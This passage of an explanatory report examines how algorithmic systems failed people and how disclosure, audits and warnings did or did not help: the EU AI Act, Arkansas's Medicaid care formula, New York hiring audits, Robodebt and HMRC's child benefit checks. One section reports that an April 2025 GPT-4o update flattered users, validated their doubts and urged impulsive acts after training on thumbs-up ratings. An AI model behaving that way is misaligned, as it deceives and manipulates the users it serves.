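| Explanation of an individual decision | Affected person who asks | Unclear |
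| Notice that one is dealing with an AI system | Anyone talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |

The delay applies to operators as well as developers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine started on time, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), but it does not help applicants who never talk to the model that scores them.

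People may be unable to use the right to an individual explanation for more than a year after it starts. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the amendment, gives the start date as 2 August 2026. That date still holds, because the article is outside the sections that the EU postponed and the amended *Article 113* keeps the general start date. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank could reasonably argue that no system meets the definition. Once people can use the right, it will go further than the GDPR by also covering decisions that a person makes based on a model's output.

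The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly, which could discourage developers from making improvements. This exemption extends to new copies, so an employer could install a hiring program in 2029 without any of these duties if the developer had first sold it in 2027 and had not significantly changed its design. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, so a city could launch a welfare model in 2027 and run it for about three years before then, compared with the four years that Rotterdam used its model.

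Public bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can ask the authority supervising AI systems for the documents that the Act requires, and that authority must get them from the developer or operator if necessary. But these bodies, too, must wait for most of the documents on high-risk systems, because developers don't have to write them yet.

Nobody knows yet whether the postponed duties will prevent harm, but earlier evidence suggests which of them might. Instructions that include error rates would let a hospital or welfare office estimate how many of its flags will be wrong. Human oversight looks weaker, because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice even when they could see how the model worked. Amsterdam had assessed Smart Check's effects on rights and described the system in a public register, but it still needed the pilot to find out whom the model was wrongly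 flagging.

### The lawsuit over home care in Arkansas

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home to give disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. In January 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with a formula. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a nurse collected answers to 286 questions, and software used them to place the person in one of 23 tiers. The state set the hours for each tier, from 6 to 81 a week, and the nurse could not move anyone to a different tier.

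Arkansas wanted an "objective tool", and its Department of Human Services says in *Court Ordered Information* that the federal government had approved the programme on that understanding. The state told the people affected very little. The formula was in a 242-page packet of rules, but the notice at the front mentioned only a merger of two programmes and a pay increase for carers. A letter in December 2015 assured people that they would "continue to receive the same services".

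By the following May, 47% of people on the programme had lost hours and 43% had gained some. Seven people who later sued had lost between 21% and 56% of their hours. One of them, Louella Jones, has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, and her help fell from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she went without food because she could not cook, and that she had to stay in soiled clothing.

Appeals to the state rarely succeeded. At one point 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and had lost 24 of his 56 weekly hours, instead contacted Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas. In May 2016 Ledgerwood and an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs sued in federal court.

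De Liban questioned Brant Fries, a professor whose organisation, interRAI, had designed the formula. He asked whether Fries could work out somebody's tier from their assessment. Fries said he could, and went through Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said Jacobs would get her hours back.

It emerged that the state's software contractor had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes problems, and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The Markup (2020) reports that these mistakes cut the hours of hundreds of people, who would have had little chance of challenging the result without the lawsuit. Fries later estimated that the missing diabetes items had hurt about 19% of people on the programme, although he considered the choice between versions a close call and not an error.

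The formula took up about 20 pages, and an expert could follow it. But reading it would not have revealed the coding mistake, which was in the software meant to apply it. Fries exposed the problem by working through one real case and comparing his answer with the computer's. Arkansas could have done that before January 2016. If 19% of people were affected, a random check of 20 assessments would have had a 98% chance of including at least one affected person.

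The check was also expensive to obtain. The court awarded Legal Aid $83,787 in fees and costs, covering 379 hours of work, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), and Jacobs had died by the time of the award.

The federal case led the state to tell people which of their answers had changed since the previous assessment, and the state then resumed using the formula. The seven people's separate case in state court was about the lack of public notice. It stopped new cuts to their own hours in February 2017, and in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula at all until it had adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that officials got an emergency rule approved the same week. They kept using the formula, and Griffen held them in contempt of court,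 but the state's supreme court overturned that decision.

*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, says that the legislature eventually told the state to drop the formula, and credits press coverage with forcing the state to correct the errors. The same lawyer's account of the following years says that the replacement system found 30% of people ineligible for any care, and that many lost care before they could appeal.

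Disclosure in Arkansas exposed errors that nobody in the state government had noticed, and some people got their hours back. It could not undo the months Jones had already gone without meals. Even without the errors, the formula could still give people too little help, because the state had chosen how many hours each tier was worth.

A similar dispute is now under way in Nebraska, which began using an interRAI assessment for people with developmental disabilities in July 2025. Nearly 900 people have had their funding cut, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). Nicholas Bessey, who is on the programme, sued in May 2026 with support from De Liban's new organisation, TechTonic Justice, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026). The Nebraska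 Department of Health and Human Services' *BAC Meeting Slides* (2026) describe the tool as standardised, validated and rigorously tested. That may well be true, but interRAI's studies of the tool can't establish whether Nebraska's own software applies it correctly or whether the state's funding levels are adequate.

### Audits of hiring software in New York

New York City requires an audit of the whole model. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it, so an applicant, unlike CK, should get information before the decision.

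The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. The audit also does not require any record of how well the people hired did their jobs. A tool that chose at random would get a ratio close to 1, and so would one that rejected good applicants from every group equally often.

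*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. That could mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results did not publish them. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with people in the auditing industry, concludes that the law had not created an effective system of audits, partly because it left key terms unclear.

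The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and when the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent three quarters of them to the wrong place.

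It is therefore hard to credit the law with preventing harm. The published ratios could help a regulator spot a biased tool, but the department mostly waited for complaints from applicants, who often had not been told that a tool was involved.

### Labels for clinical models

Since January 2025, the US health department has required companies that sell certified electronic health records to provide a label for the predictive models they supply. The label has 31 items, including the model's purpose, the patients it was trained on, how it performed in outside tests and when it should not be used. Hospital staff can look these up in the software before relying on a prediction, but patients do not get the label.

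The label is aimed at the right faults. A careful reader could learn from it that a model predicts medical costs instead of illness, or that nobody has tested the model in a hospital like hers. But a doctor who gets an alert in the middle of a shift is unlikely to read 31 items about the model. The label may be more useful to the committee that decides whether the hospital should use the model.

There is little public evidence that either group reads the labels or that anyone has changed a decision because of them. Discouragingly, many organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model months after the requirement took effect. In December 2025 the department proposed to abolish the labels as part of a broader plan to cut regulation. The companies' duties stay the same unless the department makes the proposal final.

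### One case or thousands

A person who gets an explanation of their own result can't see a pattern across many people. Amsterdam's first model had a false positive rate 18 percentage points higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, but a wrongly flagged applicant from either group might have received the same accurate explanation, about assets or previous addresses. An examiner would need results for about 110 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Similarly, a patient who asked about her own score couldn't have seen the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in patient scores.

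Giving every affected person an explanation does not solve this unless someone collects the results. It also leaves people who may be ill or poor to understand the explanation, suspect an error and find the time to pursue it. On this view, regulators would do better to focus on outcome records and audits.

But an examiner needs a reason to look, and that reason is often a person's complaint. The Arkansas inquiry began with Ledgerwood's call to a lawyer. SafeRent's formula came under scrutiny because Louis and others challenged their rejections, and a wrongly arrested man's lawsuit led to the Kentucky ruling on face recognition. People also know things about themselves that no dataset contains. De Liban found an assessment that recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated, a mistake that an auditor looking only at averages would probably have missed.

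Even a low rate of complaints can expose a widespread fault. If 300 people are affected and each independently has a 2% chance of complaining, the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. At 0.2%, the rate at which families suing UnitedHealth say patients appeal, it falls to 45%. Information that makes a mistake easier to recognise can therefore make a fault much more likely to be exposed, even if most people never use it. Complaints are a poor way to estimate how common a fault is, though, because those who complain are unlikely to be typical.

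How an agency handles complaints matters just as much. Arkansas had 196 appeals and treated each one as a dispute about a single person's needs. De Liban collected odd results from many clients and then asked the formula's designer to recalculate one of them. An appeals office could do something similar by recording which model was involved in each complaint and rerunning a sample of that model's other decisions whenever one proved wrong. In Europe, a data protection authority that has seen a firm's secret formula to settle one person's request is well placed to ask for how many other people the formula gave a wrong result.

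## Faults that were known and not stopped

Nobody in the Arkansas government had noticed the errors in its care formula until a lawyer asked the designer to recalculate one result. In other cases, people inside an organisation see a fault, or have the figures that reveal it, and the organisation goes ahead anyway. Australian government lawyers questioned the legality of a debt-collection scheme before it started, but it still ran for more than four years. OpenAI released a version of its chatbot that some testers thought was slightly off. The British tax authority stopped people's child benefit using a method that had been wrong about nearly half the people it picked out in the authority's own trial.

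### How averaging created debts

People on Australian benefits report their earnings for each fortnight, and higher earnings reduce their benefit for that fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services checked these reports against tax records in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The tax records gave a total for a longer period, often a year, so the department spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. It then looked for people whose average was higher than the income they had reported.

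Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half a year, or A$19,500 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports earning nothing in those fortnights, so she is entitled to the full benefit. But averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$750 for each. Under an illustrative rule that removes 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by (750 − 100) × 0.5 = A$325 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$4,225.

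The table compares her with a man who claimed benefits for the same 13 fortnights but secretly worked all year.

| | Lost her job | Hid his job |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight before claiming | A$1,500 | A$750 |
| Earnings per fortnight while claiming | A$0 | A$750 |
| Earnings reported while claiming | A$0 | A$0 |
| Total in the tax records | A$19,500 | A$19,500 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$4,225 | A$4,225 |
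| Real debt | A$0 | A$4,225 |

The tax records show the same total for both people, so no calculation from that total alone can tell them apart. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme, points out that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

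The department had compared benefit and tax records for years. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff used to review a file by hand when the records differed. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the difference, and anyone who failed to do so owed the money. The government took repayments out of benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, which is close to the invented woman's debt. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

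### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services handled benefits policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that the law required the government to use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight, so averaging them might be unlawful. Policy staff warned that debts calculated by averaging could be wrong. At Human Services, Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Jason Ryman, a director, shared her reservations but felt he had no time to address them, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

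A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later investigated what happened to the legal warning, and Beach quotes its findings at length. In February 2015, a briefing told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the change. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was necessary. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely said that the government would assess income as before. Ministers who had only that document could not have spotted the problem.

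In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services while it was preparing this proposal. The Royal Commission had also blamed Morrison for letting Cabinet be misled, because he never asked why the need for legislation had vanished, but the anti-corruption body found no corrupt conduct by him. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the anti-corruption body's findings clear him of misleading Cabinet.

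Human Services moved the scheme online in September 2016. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of that year. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. It found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, instead used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power.

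The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside examiner of complaints about the government, also had a chance to intervene after opening an inquiry into Robodebt in early 2017. The anti-corruption body found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry.

Government lawyers continued to raise doubts. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, said he had voiced concerns in 2017, but nobody acted on them (InDaily, *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'*, 2023). In 2018 Social Services finally asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, whose draft advice was that averaging was unlawful (InDaily Queensland, *A question of ethics*, 2023). The firm never finalised the draft, and nobody gave it to the head of the department, who said she learned of it only in November 2019 (Lawyers Weekly, *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned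 in robodebt report*). Mulgan's *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (2024) puts much of the responsibility on the heads of the legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts.

Many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling dealt with one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep collecting from everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended setting up a system to bring important rulings to senior officials' attention, and publishing first-instance decisions that raise significant legal questions.

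In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely from averages, and some of the people affected began a class action. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which the Prime Minister of Australia issued after a change of government, says the scheme ended only after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. By then, five years had passed since the first legal advice.

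### A chatbot that seemed slightly off

The warning at OpenAI was much vaguer. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version of the model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

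For this update, OpenAI added another training score, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it. The company went ahead because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

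The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause the problem, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on such ratings. The expert testers provided more independent evidence, but it is easy to give their unease too much weight in hindsight. If testers have similar misgivings about most updates, and most of those updates turn out fine, a remark that something feels off is weak grounds for cancelling a release. It would still have been a good reason to delay this one long enough to test for sycophancy.

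OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements look good.

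### What the child benefit trial had shown

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most people who move abroad lose the right to it, but some don't tell HMRC that they have left. In 2024 HMRC ran a trial to find them. It gave the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared these with flight records and sent back the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

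HMRC knew that the records could mislead. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the records can include people who cancelled their trip. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry would appear to still be abroad. The Home Office warned that the data alone could not establish where a person lived. In the trial, experienced staff therefore checked HMRC's payroll tax records for signs of continuing employment before they contacted anyone. They dropped the cases where they found such signs and suspended the benefit in the rest while the claimant gathered proof of residence.

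HMRC began using the method more widely in August 2025. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the results of both the earlier and the wider use.

| | Trial, 2024 | Wider use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
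| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible or cleared people whose payments HMRC had suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |

The trial had therefore shown that 46% of the matches were wrong, and that the payroll check caught over a quarter of the wrong ones before anybody lost money. Even with the check, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended were entitled to them. The true share may have been higher, because HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

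HMRC saw the same figures as a success. It had found 61% of the suspended claims ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately. It estimated the programme would save £14 for every £1 spent. A government board that oversees data sharing recommended wider use.

By then HMRC had decided to change the procedure. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, because the experienced staff they had planned to use were not available in time and they thought the check was too difficult for temporary workers. For trips to most European countries, they also replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one containing more than 70 questions. HMRC did not tell the board about these changes, and the board's rules did not require it to, so the board had in effect approved a procedure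 that HMRC no longer intended to follow.

It was predictable from the trial that, without the payroll check, about 46% of the suspended claimants, or 11,000 of the 23,794, would be entitled to their money. The actual number was higher, partly because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and some of them may not have been eligible. The Home Office had also searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards, so some parents came under suspicion because of trips they had taken before their child was born.

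HMRC realised around the middle of October that something was wrong, as calls from claimants increased and the press and members of Parliament took up their cases. It nevertheless opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped at the end of the month, reintroduced a simpler payroll check, and had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. About 7% of eligible claimants, roughly 1,000 people, were still waiting for a decision at the end of December.

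When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it checked payroll records first and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. The travel data can still be wrong, but a wrongly flagged parent can now keep their payments by answering the letter in time.

### Why organisations carry on

HMRC estimated that the 2025 enquiries would save £60 million, or about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, equivalent to 23 pence for each of the 14,156 people who had wrongly lost payments.

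Let *g* be what an operator gains from a correct flag, *c* what it loses from a wrong one, and *d* the false discovery rate. Leaving aside staff costs, flagging people pays whenever

(1 − *d*)*g* > *dc*.

With *g* at £6,300 and *c* at 23 pence, HMRC would make a net gain even if 99% of its flags were wrong. The formula leaves out the distress of a family that suddenly loses income. If HMRC had owed £500 to each person it wrongly suspended, it would have paid about £7 million, and the programme would still have been worthwhile. But £2.7 million of that would have gone to the 5,327 people whom payroll records could have cleared, which would have been a strong reason to wait until trained staff were available.

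HMRC did face other consequences after it decided to move the payroll check. It handled more than 22,500 calls and lost some public trust, but the staff who made the decision had no figures for these effects at the time. HMRC measured ineligible claims and money saved, but did not directly measure how claimants fared. Similarly, OpenAI could measure whether users liked the model but not whether it was flattering them. Because neither organisation directly measured the harm, people who worried about it had only their judgement to set against the numbers.

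A savings target makes a known fault harder to stop. The Australian government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. Once that figure was in the budget, anyone who said averaging was unlawful was also saying the government would have to find the money elsewhere. The Royal Commission described a "pervasive sense of pressure" that spread down from senior management. Money collected from people who owed nothing also looked like a saving, as it had with MiDAS in Michigan.

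Keeping a person in the process is a common safeguard, but that person may have neither the time nor the authority to stop anything. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look safe while shifting blame to frontline staff. HMRC's suspensions fit this description well. The agency told auditors that it made no automated decisions, because staff had suspended each payment manually. But those staff were following a procedure of suspending payments first and looking at the evidence later.

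Green would require an agency to show that human oversight of a system works before adopting it, and would then open the agency's case to public review. The trial partly supports this approach, because experienced staff with access to payroll records spared 527 people an enquiry. Human review can therefore work when reviewers have training and an independent source of information. Under Green's rule, HMRC would have had to produce new evidence before it handed the work to temporary staff without the payroll check.

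In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford reject the assumption that people who can see inside a system can therefore govern it. They argue that disclosure achieves little if those responsible can ignore it without consequences. Robodebt from 2017 to 2019 is a strong example, because the department kept using the method even though it was publicly known and tribunals had rejected it.

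Publicity worked better on HMRC, which stopped new enquiries within weeks. Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot because of its own results. One possible reason is that both had less to lose by stopping. HMRC expected to make up most of the savings later, and Amsterdam still had its caseworkers. The Australian government would have had to admit that it had no legal basis for debts it had already collected.

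Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations are about getting warnings to people who can act on them. A Cabinet proposal should include any advice on whether it needs new legislation. If officials decide not to have draft legal advice finalised, they should record their reasons within three months. Managers should have a process for responding to concerns from frontline staff. The Commission also wants independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Such a review could help with a more complicated model, but it would have added little here, because Robodebt's critics already understood income averaging.

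### What the records made possible later

Even when seeing a fault doesn't prevent harm, it can still help people hold someone responsible. The first Robodebt settlement, in June 2021, gave the victims about A$112 million. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that the judge, Bernard Murphy, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and that he cited the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

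The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal in September 2024, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the original amount, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

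About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most people who repaid money can take A$1,750 without proving further loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring them more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Beach writes that there are many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

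Individual accountability has been more limited. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which found that only Withnell and Wilson had acted corruptly. It referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence and could not use key admissions from its investigation in a criminal trial. The administrators expect to finish the individual compensation payments in July 2028, more than 13 years after Morrison signed the briefing.

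Later inquiries also depend on what an operator chose to record. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long eligible claimants waited on average to get their payments back, or how many people received the 14-page letter. Without those figures, it is hard to judge whether £3,200 was adequate compensation.
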